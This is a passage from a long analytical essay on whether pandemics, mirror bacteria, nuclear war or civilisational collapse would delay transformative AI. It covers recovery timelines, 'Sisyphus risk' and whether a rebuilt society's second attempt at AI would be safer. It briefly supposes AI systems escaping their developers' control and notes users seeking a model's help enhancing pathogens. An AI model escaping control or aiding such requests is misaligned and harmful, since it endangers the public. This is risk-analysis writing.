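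Some scientists doubt the danger. The biochemist David Perrin told Science Focus, in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, that the evidence for immune evasion is weak, that several common antibiotics should work, and that drug-resistant germs are probably a bigger threat. His objection is a good reason to study mirror molecules, which are harmless by comparison, but building the organism to settle the question would be reckless. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford et al., 2026) argues that prevention has to come first because containment may become impossible with the first successful experiment. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports a possible way to detect mirror life, but detection would be of limited use without a way to stop it.

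Mirror bacteria would not fit the table of delays. An ordinary pandemic ends when enough people are immune, and the survivors can go back to their factories. If mirror bacteria became established in the environment, they could keep infecting people and crops, so undamaged factories might stay empty and, in the worst case, humans would go extinct.

The scientists expect mirror bacteria to be feasible in 10 to 30 years, or between about 2034 and 2054. Transformative AI would come first on the AI Futures Project's timeline, but either could come first on Erdil's. AI that speeds up biology might make mirror bacteria feasible sooner.

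### Whether automation protects industry

If AI systems and robots ran the mines, power stations and chip plants, a pandemic could kill a large share of humanity without shutting these down, because machines do not catch diseases. The machines would need electricity and materials, but not food. A handful of AI systems could also hold the practical knowledge of almost every trade, and copying one is far quicker than training an engineer. On this argument, a pandemic can set AI back a long way only if it happens before robots can do most physical work, and that may leave only a few years of danger.

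Those years were not over in late 2026. South Korea, which has the most automated factories in the world, had only about one industrial robot for every ten manufacturing workers in 2023. Most industrial robots repeat a single task in a fixed place. Modern chip plants move wafers between machines automatically, but engineers and technicians still install, adjust and repair the machines.

Data centres show the same division of labour. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Software handled nearly all the restarts, but 220 of the interruptions came from faulty chips or their memory, and software cannot replace a broken part. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing about 9% of the chips a year.

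Laboratories may stop needing human workers sooner than most workplaces. NTI's *Risky Business* suggests that AI could run fully automated research within a decade. But laboratory work repeats the same steps in an orderly building, and is much more predictable than repairing a power line after a storm. Automated laboratories could also make dangerous biology easier, so laboratory automation may increase the risk before other kinds of automation reduce it.

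Before robots are available, AI might still help by coaching inexperienced people through the work of those who have died. The best evidence on this is again the Active Site trial, and it is discouraging, because novices with AI did no better at skilled manual work than novices with the internet. If later models coach well, they will help attackers do laboratory work as well as help survivors run power stations.

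The protection could also fail in a long blackout, which would shut down the data centres that AI systems run in. If companies had already replaced many of their human experts with AI, a country could lose much of its expertise. Partial automation might therefore make industry more fragile for a time, although no pandemic has tested this.

### Pandemics made with AI's help

The setbacks considered so far come from catastrophes that AI did not cause, but AI may help cause an engineered pandemic. Kaelber (2026) reports in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Scientists have also shown that AI can help produce new viruses, and Guerra (2026) treats this in *Newly created viruses are a warning* as a reason to build several layers of defence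 now.

If an attacker used AI to cause a pandemic, the pandemic would still delay transformative AI. It could kill chip engineers whether the attacker had learned from AI or from textbooks, so in a timeline it belongs with the other setbacks. But because AI would be one of its causes, anyone who adds the risks from AI to the risks from pandemics should count it only once.

Faster AI progress makes early transformative AI more likely and may also raise the yearly risk of a pandemic. The earlier calculation of late futures treated these two probabilities as separate. If AI has a 95% chance of arriving within ten years without interruption, and a pandemic killing 10% of humanity would always delay it past that date, then at a risk of 0.02% a year such pandemics account for about 2% of the futures in which AI is late. At 0.1% a year, they account for about 9%.

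An AI-assisted outbreak could also cause a long delay without doing much physical damage. If an outbreak killed 200,000 people and investigators traced it to a chatbot, no chip plant would have to close, but governments might restrict AI development for years, probably with voters' support. Stockpiles of food and spare transformers would not shorten that delay, because it would come from a political decision.

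## Rebuilding after a collapse of industry

The worst of these wars and pandemics would leave most people dead and no industry working anywhere. How long this delayed AI would depend on how quickly survivors could rebuild from farming, or even from hunting and gathering. No industrial society has ever had to do this, so the evidence comes from how people lived before industry, how farming and industry first began, and what survivors would find among the ruins.

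### How many people would survive

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, Rodriguez (2020) studied three possible collapses. In each, nearly all the world's systems for food, water, power, transport, communication and government fail together for more than six months.

Survivors would at first live on stored food and other supplies. Rodriguez estimates that these would support billions of people for only several months to a year. She expects violent competition until the population fell to hundreds of millions or fewer, when the remaining supplies might last a decade or more. If only 800,000 people survived, most food would spoil before they could eat it.

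Survivors would have to learn to feed themselves before their supplies ran out. This can be hard even for fit, well-equipped people. The Franklin expedition, more than 100 explorers stranded in the Arctic in the 1840s, died where Inuit hunters had lived for generations. But between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and Rodriguez expects at least a tenth of the survivors among them to be able to continue. She cites estimates that the Earth could feed about 10 million hunter-gatherers, or perhaps up to three billion farmers on a mostly vegetarian diet.

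| Initial catastrophe | Survivors at first | Survivors after famine and fighting | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% die, with buildings and climate unharmed | 4 billion | Millions to hundreds of millions | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% die, with a nuclear winter | 800 million | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% die, in a nuclear and biological war | 800,000 | Tens to hundreds of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

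In the first case, she doubts that industry would collapse everywhere at all.

Extinction is unlikely because every group of survivors would have to die out. Suppose eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all 800 die out is 0.99^800, or about one in 3,000. If the same people live in 80 groups of 100,000, the chance of extinction rises to 45%, but Rodriguez finds it hard to believe that a group so large would almost certainly die out. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than survival when the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000.

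This arithmetic assumes that each group survives or dies out independently of the others. If there were a 5% chance of a further disaster that no group could survive, the risk of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were. Rodriguez acknowledges the problem and says she spent only an hour or two on several parts of the analysis. Her conclusion is still plausible, because a population of 100 to 1,000 people could be enough to repopulate the Earth.

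### From farming back to industry

Rodriguez published a draft in 2022 about the next step, regaining industry, and warned that parts of it were probably wrong. She considered a pessimistic case in which the survivors' descendants had lost farming as well as industry.

Farming should return quickly. People in several parts of the world invented it independently after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, so it probably depends more on a stable climate than on luck. Rodriguez expects survivors to be farming again within years if the climate allows it.

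The Industrial Revolution is harder to judge because it happened only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. That doesn't prove it was a fluke, because goods and ideas already travelled widely, and other countries copied Britain before they had time to industrialise on their own. Some historians think that the Roman Empire or Song dynasty China came close to industrialising. By the twelfth century, China had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machines. Other historians think that Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonial wealth and a culture of invention.

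Rodriguez guessed that if history restarted from the first farms, an industrial revolution would take 10,000 years on average. In her pessimistic version, Britain was lucky to industrialise when it did, and only one rerun in ten would industrialise as early. The average is then 90,000 years. She shortened both figures to allow for what survivors would inherit.

| What differs from the first time | Effect on the speed of progress |
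|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but many leftover objects | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books and machines | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth, thanks to hygiene and medicine | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All of these multiplied together | About 3 to 90 times |

This gives 100 to 3,700 years in the main version, and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic one.

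The multiplier for institutions is the largest and has the least evidence behind it. Rodriguez calls her view of institutions very speculative, and property law or the scientific method might not survive generations of hunger. Without that multiplier, the combined effect is a factor of only about 0.5 to 9, and the main estimate becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years.

She also put the chance of regaining today's technology at between 97% and 99.99%. She assumed that only natural extinction, at a risk of about one in 870,000 a year, could stop the survivors. That assumption almost guarantees a high estimate, because it ignores the possibility that a society survives but never industrialises. By 2022 she thought lasting stagnation was somewhat more likely than before, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder, and temperatures might not return to current levels for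 hundreds of thousands of years.

The philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance of eventually regaining today's technology at well over 95%, even if a catastrophe killed 99.9% of people and left eight million. The video channel A Happier World, summarising his book *What We Owe the Future*, points out that the Black Death killed about a tenth of the world's population but did little to hold back technology. This is weak evidence about rebuilding, because medieval society never collapsed.

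Some readers of Rodriguez's draft thought her estimates were far too long. One suggested about 200 years, with a century to reach the level of ancient Athens and another to reach industry. On this view, people originally spent most of the time discovering what was possible. Survivors would already know that engines, vaccines and aeroplanes work, and rulers who had heard of aeroplanes would have a strong reason to pay for engineers.

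Surviving examples of a technology may not be enough to rebuild it. Europeans mostly lost the ability to make concrete after the fall of Rome, although the Pantheon's concrete dome was still standing. Small populations can also lose whole crafts, as when people in the Torres Islands of Vanuatu lost the ability to build seagoing canoes. But modern survivors would have detailed textbooks as well as ruins. If tens of millions of people survived and kept teaching their children to read, a reasonable guess is that regaining industry would take a few centuries. If literacy died out, it could take thousands of years.

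### Coal, metal and crops

Britain industrialised using coal that was easy to reach, and miners and drillers have since removed much of the world's most accessible coal, oil and ore. In *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (2015), Lewis Dartnell concludes that industrialising again without fossil fuels would be very difficult at best.

One problem is starting without cheap coal. The first steam engines wasted about 99% of the energy in their fuel, which was tolerable at a coal mine, where fuel was almost free. Dartnell, in a passage reprinted by *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), doubts that people without such cheap fuel would get the chance to test and improve these wasteful machines. Survivors might be able to skip that stage by copying later engines or starting with water wheels and generators. Researchers who fitted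 a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it, compared with the roughly 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy the average European uses a year in all forms.

Heat is a harder problem, because making iron, cement and glass requires very high temperatures. Another extract from Dartnell's essay, *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, explains that mirrors that concentrate sunlight struggle to match the heat of a blast furnace and depend on the local climate. Survivors would therefore have to burn something, and wood charcoal is the best candidate. Lall (2015), in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*, identifies the essay's answer as Brazil, where some ironmakers still run blast furnaces on charcoal from plantation trees.

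A rough calculation suggests that a shortage of coal would limit the size of a new industrial society more than it would prevent one from starting, because wood could replace coal on a small scale. A good plantation grows about ten tonnes of dry wood per hectare each year, which contains around 50,000 kilowatt-hours of energy. One person using as much energy as a European does today would need about 0.8 hectares. Ten million people would need 80,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Austria, and eight billion would need about 64 million square kilometres, more than one and a half times the area of the world's forests. The real areas would be larger, because turning wood into charcoal or electricity wastes much of the energy.

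Some coal also remains near the surface. In Rodriguez's analysis, survivors use the North Antelope Rochelle mine, a huge open pit in Wyoming. That would help people in North America, but survivors in Australia or Africa would need local coal or ships to carry it. MacAskill thinks the chance of regaining today's technology would fall below 90% if people had used up the easily accessible fossil fuels before the catastrophe. Dartnell's argument becomes stronger as the world burns more of these fuels.

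Metal would be easier to find than it was during the first industrialization, at least for a while. Ruined cities would be full of refined steel, copper and aluminium, and melting scrap takes less skill than smelting ore. Rodriguez and Carl Shulman have suggested that leftover materials could make up for lost resources. Salvaged parts could also save time. Engineers took 200 to 300 years to develop the accurate metal screws they needed to build precise machines, but survivors could take a good screw from an old lathe and use it to cut more.

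The supply of scrap metal would not last, because steel rusts and recycling wastes some metal each time. If each round of recycling loses 5%, half the metal is gone after 13 or 14 rounds. Scrap would greatly help people rebuilding within a century or two, but it would be much less help to a society that started a thousand years after the collapse.

To restart farming, survivors would need older crop varieties from farms or seed vaults, because many modern crops are hybrids whose seeds do not reliably produce the same plants. They would also need phosphorus for fertiliser. Crushed bones could supply small farms, but industrial farming would eventually need mines. Rodriguez expects phosphorus deposits to last for centuries, while other writers worry that people will use the richest deposits first and the phosphorus will end up in the sea. A disease that wiped out the grass family would be much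 worse, because wheat, rice and maize are all grasses. Perhaps only one early farming civilisation, the one in the Andes, could have managed without grasses, because it grew potatoes.

### The argument for irrecoverable collapse

Even with enough fuel and food, there might be too few people to rebuild industry. The population economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears argue that populations do not automatically grow, and that technological progress depends on population size. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum combines these points into a warning about "irrecoverable collapse", in which population, science and industry never return to their earlier levels. Humans might then survive for a very long time without ever building computers again.

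The time a population takes to recover depends heavily on its growth rate. If eight million survivors increased by 2% a year, they would number a billion, about the world's population in 1800, after roughly 240 years. This would take about 485 years at 1% a year, and nearly 5,000 years at 0.1%, which is closer to the rate for much of preindustrial history.

Hunger and disease are more serious threats to rebuilding than permanently low birth rates. If food production grew only as fast as the population, nearly everyone would have to keep farming, and few people would be free to build machines. Low birth rates are unlikely to prevent rebuilding, because families and cultures that had more children would make up a growing share of the population. Survivors would also lack many of the conditions that go with small families today, such as good contraception and long schooling.

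This trap held back earlier societies, but survivors would start with better knowledge. Rodriguez estimates that crop rotation, simple fertilisers and good tools could let one farm worker feed five other people. Even without advanced medicine, clean water, soap, and a drink of sugar, salt and water for people with diarrhoea would save many children. The possibility of irrecoverable collapse is a good reason to doubt a 99.99% chance of recovery, but it does not show that recovery is unlikely, unless the climate or a persistent disease also keeps farming poor.

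### Recovery and the dangers after it

Discussions of recovery often stop when a society regains roughly the technology of 1945. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, by the forum author Arepo, treats this as the start of a dangerous stage. The model divides the future into seven states:

- extinction
- a struggle for survival
- preindustrial society
- industrial society
- the "time of perils", when people can make weapons able to destroy their own civilisation
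- self-sustaining settlements on at least two planets
- settlements around at least two stars, which the model treats as lasting safety

Each state has a probability of leading to each of the others. In the simplest version, these probabilities stay the same however often civilisation collapses. A second version allows them to worsen with every collapse, as resources run down. A third divides the time of perils into years of progress to include shorter setbacks.

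Arepo gives an example of a short setback, assuming that the risk of a collapse during the time of perils is 0.2% a year. An economic depression that set progress back ten years would add ten years of this risk, which lowers the chance of getting through without a collapse by about 2%. If a collapse would itself reduce the chance of eventual success by 20%, the depression reduces that chance by 20% of 2%, or 0.4%.

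The same method works for repeated collapses. In the table, the yearly risk stays at 0.2%. The first attempt needs another 150 years to reach safety, and each later attempt takes twice as long as the one before because the easiest resources have been used up. The 150 years and the doubling are made up for illustration.

| Attempt | Years in the time of perils | Chance of getting through without a collapse |
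|---|---|---|
| First | 150 | 74% |
| Second | 300 | 55% |
| Third | 600 | 30% |
| Fourth | 1,200 | 9% |

Suppose that after the first collapse, survivors have a 95% chance of regaining 1945 technology. Their chance of doing that and then getting through the second attempt is 0.95 × 55%, or about 52%, down from 74% before the collapse. The collapse would greatly reduce their prospects even though they were likely to recover from it.

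The result depends heavily on the assumption that the second attempt takes twice as long as the first. If it also took 150 years, the 52% would rise to 70%. Survivors might also be more careful with dangerous technology. If they halved the yearly risk to 0.1%, their chance of getting through 300 years would be 74%, the same as for the first attempt's 150 years. Nobody knows whether lost resources or lessons from the disaster would matter more.

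The kind of catastrophe also matters, because machines and materials that a pandemic left intact could help several later societies as well as the first survivors. If 10,000 years passed before a new civilisation arose, forests would have regrown and much of the extra carbon dioxide would have left the air, but most useful scrap would have rusted away.

Arepo acknowledges that the model treats AI crudely. Advanced AI could end the time of perils long before anyone settles another planet, or it could be the greatest danger of that period.

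### Regaining industry, chips and AI

Regaining industry is only the first of three delays before transformative AI. Rodriguez's main calculation estimates the time until a new industrial revolution, but today's chips came more than two centuries after the original Industrial Revolution.

| What survivors must regain | How long it took the first time | What could make it faster | What could make it slower |
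|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | About 11,000 years after farming began | Textbooks, scrap and machines to copy | Less accessible fuel and a small population |
| Today's leading-edge chips | About 260 years after industry began | Knowing which materials and designs work | Too few customers, suppliers and skilled workers |
| AI like GPT-3 | About 60 years after the first chips | Knowing that large neural networks work | Too few chips and too little digital text |

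South Korea shows how fast a country can catch up when other countries are already ahead. Samsung was making memory chips in 1983, 30 years after the Korean War had ruined the country's economy. Samsung could buy designs and machines abroad and sell its chips to richer countries. After a worldwide collapse, no country would be far enough ahead to sell the machines or buy the chips.

After a collapse, the economy could be too small to support making leading-edge chips for a long time. A new leading-edge chip plant costs about $20 billion. If ten million people each produced $10,000 worth of goods and services a year, one plant would cost a fifth of their annual output. They would also have to rebuild the supply chain and relearn the skills that were never written down. A society might therefore have railways, electricity and simple computers for generations before it could make a modern AI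 chip.

A society rebuilding after a collapse might be able to train useful language models without first regaining the most advanced chip plants. An Nvidia graphics chip from 2006, made with a 90-nanometre process, could perform about 350 billion operations a second. At 40% of that speed, about 70,000 of them could do in a year the 3 × 10^23 operations used to train GPT-3. Training GPT-4 in the same time would take more than four million. These figures ignore memory and the connections between chips, which would make the job much harder. Transforming the economy with AI would take far more computing power, unless surviving or rediscovered algorithms were much more efficient.

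Training text would be a smaller obstacle if enough books survived. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A million books of 100,000 words each would contain 100 billion words, so a few large libraries could supply enough once people had machines to scan them.

The waits for industry, chips and AI would overlap, since people could study old AI textbooks while still building power stations. If industry took 3,000 years to return, another century for chips and AI would hardly change the total. If industry returned within 100 years, chips could be the longest wait. A reasonable guess in that case is that transformative AI would arrive 150 to 300 years after the collapse, although a society that grew slowly could take much longer.

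## Whether a second approach to advanced AI would go better or worse

If survivors regained computers and tried to build advanced AI, they would face dangers that researchers already worry about, such as losing control of systems more capable than people. How well they coped would depend partly on their ability to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, which is called alignment, and partly on how careful and cooperative their governments and companies were. A catastrophe could damage both, though some writers have suggested that it would also give people more time to prepare.

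### Sisyphus risk

William MacAskill considers a society that has built superintelligent AI and made it safe, but then suffers a war that destroys the AI systems and sets technology back by at least a century. Once the survivors recover, they would have to build superintelligence again, and this time they could fail to do it safely. MacAskill calls this extra danger "Sisyphus risk", after the man in Greek myth who had to keep pushing the same boulder up a hill.

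Let *p* be the chance that the first attempt ends in an existential catastrophe, and *q* the chance that a society that gets through it later suffers such a setback. If the second attempt is as dangerous as the first, the total risk is:

*P* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*qp*

The second term, the Sisyphus risk, is the probability that society survives the first attempt (1 − *p*), suffers a setback (*q*) and then meets disaster on the second attempt (*p*).

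MacAskill takes *p* from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, or 17%. If the chance of a setback is 10%, the second attempt adds 0.83 × 0.10 × 0.17, or about 1.4 percentage points, for a total of 18.4%. This assumes that survivors always recover. If 5% of setbacks were permanent, and those also counted as existential catastrophes, the possibility of a setback would add about 1.8 points.

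A society could also suffer a setback after its second attempt, or its third. If *p* and *q* never change, each setback returns society to its starting point, where it faces the same eventual risk *E* as before. So *E* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*qE*, which gives:

*E* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*q*)

If each attempt carries Ord's 17% risk, a 10% chance of a setback each time raises the eventual risk to 18.5%, and a 50% chance raises it to 29%. Unless setbacks are very likely, the danger of each attempt matters much more than the number of attempts. When the risk per attempt and the chance of a setback are both 10%, cutting the first by one percentage point lowers the eventual risk ten times as much as cutting the second by one point.

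Sisyphus risk makes a bigger difference to estimates for nuclear war. Ord put the chance that a nuclear war directly causes an existential catastrophe this century at about 0.1%. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a nuclear war undoes a successful transition to superintelligence, and that the second attempt has a 10% risk of disaster. That adds 0.5 percentage points, five times Ord's estimate of the direct risk.

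MacAskill thinks the objection that a safe superintelligence would prevent wars and pandemics is too optimistic about how quickly and completely such systems would take charge of the world's safety. Several rival governments might each have superintelligent AI, and AI might make weapons cheaper before anyone had built good defences. But a pandemic would be much less of a threat once robots could run the economy. The 10% chance of a setback is an illustrative figure, and there is little evidence for or against it.

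### A setback before transformative AI

A nuclear war in 2028 would probably come before transformative AI, so the war would replace the first attempt with a later one rather than undo a successful one. Society would still face the danger only once, so adding up the risks of two attempts would be a mistake.

The right comparison is between the attempt that would have happened and the one that happens after the catastrophe. Let *p*₁ be the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe if there is no setback, *p*₂ the chance that it does so after a setback, and *r* the chance that society recovers enough to try. Without the setback, the chance of success is 1 − *p*₁. With it, the chance is *r*(1 − *p*₂). The loss is the difference:

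*L* = (1 − *p*₁) − *r*(1 − *p*₂) = (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*₁) + *r*(*p*₂ − *p*₁)

In the last expression, the first term is the loss from societies that would have succeeded but never recover. The second is the change in AI risk for those that do recover, and it is negative if the later attempt is safer. The table uses a 95% chance of recovery, slightly below the estimates from MacAskill and Rodriguez.

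| AI risk without a setback | AI risk after a setback | Change in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | Down 14 points |
| 10% | 10% | Down 4.5 points |
| 10% | 5% | About zero |
| 50% | 75% | Down 26 points |
| 50% | 50% | Down 2.5 points |
| 50% | 25% | Up 21 points |

If AI risk is 10% today, survivors would have to halve it to make up for the 5% chance of never recovering. If the chance of recovery were only 80%, even a perfectly safe second attempt would leave the chance of success 10 percentage points lower than it is today. Recovery from a setback of a few years is almost certain, so the result depends almost entirely on whether the later attempt is safer.

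Any estimate of the chance of recovery also has to account for other disasters that could happen while society waits for AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) adds up Ord's risk estimates for dangerous new technologies other than AI, mainly engineered pandemics and unforeseen threats, and gets about 8% over a century, close to his 10% for AI. An aligned superintelligence might protect people from these threats. A war that destroyed chip plants but spared biology laboratories could therefore be especially harmful, because advanced biological weapons might arrive before the AI that could help stop them, whereas a full collapse would delay both.

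The formula leaves out deaths from the catastrophe, which could number in the billions. It also treats every future without an existential catastrophe as equally good, whether people in it are free or barely better off than slaves.

### What survivors would know about AI

MacAskill expects a collapse to destroy most knowledge about alignment. Few people work on alignment, and much of what they know is unwritten judgement about which training methods work and how to interpret a model's odd behaviour. A collapse that killed 90–99% of people would probably kill most of these researchers and leave the rest struggling to survive. Their papers are mostly digital files, which would decay without power and maintenance.

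This loss would be worse after transformative AI than before it. In the scenario MacAskill describes, society has a working method for making superintelligence safe and then loses it. A war in 2028 would destroy only partial progress toward such a method, along with the research groups that might have completed it.

How surviving alignment knowledge compares with surviving knowledge about building AI matters more than how much alignment knowledge survives. Several readers made versions of this point in reply to MacAskill. Survivors would be in the most danger if they could quickly build powerful AI but had lost everything people had learned about controlling it. That could happen, because the main ideas behind today's AI might fit in a small book. But many alignment methods closely resemble the methods that make AI capable. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains a model by rewarding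 good answers, whether the aim is better mathematics or better behaviour. A society that rediscovered one use would probably find the other. It is still unclear whether today's alignment methods would work on a superintelligence.

Survivors would have good reason to search the ruins for old research, because an investor who knew which technologies had succeeded the first time could become very rich. They might also find warnings about AI, and a society that knew its predecessors had almost built superintelligence could start planning for it early. But it would also know that large neural networks work, so companies might invest heavily in them as soon as they had enough computers. The first society had decades of disappointing AI research before the technology became powerful, whereas a second might go from its first useful models to superhuman ones much faster.

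The outcome would also depend on how computing power returned. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* warns about a "hardware overhang", in which powerful chips are so cheap and plentiful that many small teams can build superintelligence. Some of those teams could not afford safety staff, and governments would struggle to monitor them all. If a setback destroyed chip plants but researchers kept improving algorithms, AI abilities could jump suddenly when chip production resumed. But if chips stayed scarce for decades, only a few large developers could build advanced AI, and they would be easier to regulate.

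### Warnings, poverty and rivalry

A war or pandemic might frighten people into being more careful. Nick Beckstead examined this hope in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), which explains why a funder concerned with humanity's distant future should also care about disasters short of extinction. Beckstead thinks people learn narrow lessons from catastrophes. For example, advocates of better pandemic defences often cite the 1918 influenza, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons.

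Soeren Mindermann, a reader, replied that the influenza was not caused by a failure of cooperation between countries, and that a catastrophe caused by such a failure might teach governments to cooperate on other dangers. Beckstead doubted this because failures of cooperation have helped cause many terrible wars, which don't seem to have made countries much better at cooperating on climate change.

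Whether the catastrophe made AI safer could therefore depend on its cause. A natural pandemic would give survivors no particular reason to fear AI. If a country started a nuclear war because it was losing an AI race, the connection to AI would be obvious. Even then, one government might conclude that nobody should race to build superintelligence, and another that it should have won the race sooner.

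Poverty would probably make AI more dangerous. A poor country has more to gain from a technology that promises cheap food and medicine, and less money to test it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that people in a severe crisis might be desperate enough to try anything that could help. Scarcer fuel and minerals could also prolong the time of perils. For such reasons, *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (Arepo, 2023) separates the present time of perils from all later ones, so that users can assign them different risks.

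MacAskill gives a more general reason to expect a second attempt to be riskier. He thinks present-day society is handling AI better than most societies would, although he calls this a low bar. If that is right, a society that replaced it would probably be closer to average and handle AI worse. In his example, AI risk is 5% the first time and 20% the second. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks the present AI race is unusually reckless should expect a second attempt to be safer.

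That disagreement is hard to settle because there is only one society to observe. The direct effects of a catastrophe are easier to judge, and most of them are bad. Poverty, distrust and military rivalry would all encourage people to build AI before they could control it. A second attempt made within a few decades, while those conditions lasted, would probably be more dangerous than the first. If the second attempt came several centuries later, there is much less basis for guessing whether it would be more or less dangerous.

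### Whether the outcome is a matter of luck

Even if society stayed the same, the risk of a second attempt would depend on whether the risk of the first came from chance or from not knowing a fixed outcome. The forum commenter simon illustrated this with two coins. One is ordinary, and the other has either two heads or two tails, but you don't know which. Before the first flip, the chance of heads is 50% for both. If both land heads, the ordinary coin could still land tails next time, but the other will always land heads.

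Alignment might be like the second coin. Perhaps enough training data and effort reliably make AI safe, or perhaps they never do, and people don't know which. A society that had succeeded once could then expect to succeed again, and Sisyphus risk from AI would disappear. In a mixed case, AI risk might be 10%, with half of it coming from the possibility that alignment is impossible. Surviving the first attempt would rule out that possibility, so the risk on the second attempt would be only about 5%.

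MacAskill accepted the point and added that it makes engineered pandemics relatively more important, because whether someone releases a deadly disease seems to depend more on chance. It also reduces the value of alignment research today, since research can't change the result if alignment is either easy or impossible.

This reassurance does not apply to a setback before transformative AI, because nobody has seen how the first attempt turns out. If the difficulty of alignment depends only on the technology, survivors face the same unknown as people today. On that assumption alone, *p*₂ equals *p*₁, and at a risk of 10% the only loss is the 4.5 percentage points from societies that never recover.

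The coin comparison also leaves out human behaviour. A method that works every time it is used can still fail to protect people if a company skips it to save money. So even if alignment were fairly easy, a careless or divided society could still cause a disaster on its second attempt.

### Whether a catastrophe would buy time for safety

Some writers have wondered whether a catastrophe could help by delaying AI until people are ready for it. In 2010, users of LessWrong, an online forum that hosted many early discussions of AI risk, debated whether rebuilding after a nuclear war would give people more time to think about existential risks. One user agreed that more time would be useful, other things being equal, but thought the damage to clear thinking from a nuclear war would outweigh the benefit. The user also doubted that anyone could usefully plan for an advanced technology before a serious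 research programme to build it existed.

Mindermann raised the idea again in reply to Beckstead's GiveWell post. He wrote that people who think society will not be wise enough when advanced AI arrives might even see a catastrophe as the only way to a good outcome. In the best case, survivors might have a few hundred more years of social progress, perhaps as much as in the past few hundred. He called that assumption about society debatable and the best case fairly optimistic.

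*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives a rough guess that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers this risk by about one percentage point. Ord's estimates of the existential risk from nuclear war, climate change, natural pandemics and natural disasters add up to only about 0.003% a year. If these were the only other dangers, a peaceful delay would be well worthwhile.

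A delay caused by a catastrophe would be much less useful. If a war postponed AI by ten years and alignment researchers kept working at full speed, risk would fall by ten points under the one-point rule. If they lost half of that time to hunger, military service or a lack of computers, the reduction would be five points, and a five-point rise in risk from worse international relations would cancel it. The one-point rule is a rough guess, and its author expects war to make AI more dangerous by encouraging competition and making agreements harder to reach.

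Longer delays would be even less efficient. Beckstead argues that it is very hard to prepare for a technology decades in advance, because nobody knows what work it will require. After a collapse that delayed AI by 200 years, people might spend 150 of those years without computers powerful enough to study anything like modern AI. They would have to do most of their alignment research in the last few decades, as people did the first time. Better schools, courts and governments could still make the earlier years valuable, but a collapse would damage these too, and Beckstead sees no clear reason to expect a collapse to slow technology more than social progress.

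The idea looks most attractive to someone who thinks AI is very likely to end in disaster, but it depends on the risk being lower after a setback. With a risk of 50% today and 25% after a setback, the formula gives a 21-point improvement in the chance of success. However, if AI is dangerous because alignment is technically very hard, it will probably still be hard for the survivors. If the danger comes from reckless competition, a war is unlikely to fix that. When both risks are 50%, the setback lowers the chance of success by 2.5 points and also kills an enormous number of people.

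Even people who badly want more time have strong reasons not to welcome a war, because nobody could control how far it spread, whether it caused a nuclear winter or which government emerged strongest. In a later LessWrong exchange, one user argued that a nuclear war would only postpone the alignment problem and probably leave civilisation less able to solve it. The user preferred to slow the growth of computing power and use the time for alignment research and better government, though the proposal included military means. Another user warned that destroying chips could lead to a hardware overhang once companies replaced them. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* recommends slowing the most dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, and it lists keeping the peace among the actions most likely to help.

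An agreed pause could provide extra years without destroying the laboratories, institutions and trust that make those years useful. Such a pause might be very hard to negotiate, but that would not make the delay caused by a catastrophe more valuable. It is also wrong to kill people for a speculative benefit to others, whatever the estimated risk from AI.

### Democracy and values after a collapse

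A second attempt could avoid an existential catastrophe and still lead to a worse future, if the people in charge had worse values. Beckstead worries about this because most of the progress on democracy, religious tolerance, women's rights and abolishing slavery is recent, and nobody fully understands what caused it. He compares civilisation to a sapling whose owner knows little about trees. It has grown well so far, but the owner can't be sure it will keep growing after losing 40% of its branches.

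MacAskill also expects values to get worse after a catastrophe. He thinks the world is more democratic than it would usually be if history were rerun, so a society that started over would probably be less democratic. He expects survivors to be less trusting, less cooperative and less open to changing their moral views.

*Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* (OscarD, 2026) argues that both are too confident. OscarD imagines a war that starts because one country is falling behind in AI, followed by a nuclear winter that leaves fewer than a billion people alive. China, Russia, the Middle East and much of Africa would be in similar trouble to the United States and Europe, whereas Beckstead had suggested that a catastrophe might hit open societies hardest. The least affected places would probably be Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly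 South Africa, which are unusually democratic. OscarD based this list partly on answers from AI models.

OscarD also points out that survivors might live in many separate societies, and that the first to regain industry would have the most influence over the rest. Countries with democratic and inclusive institutions tend to do better economically in the long run, so the leader might well be a democracy. If rebuilding took decades or a few centuries, people in places like New Zealand might still remember democracy and want it back, and they would probably remember that slavery is wrong.

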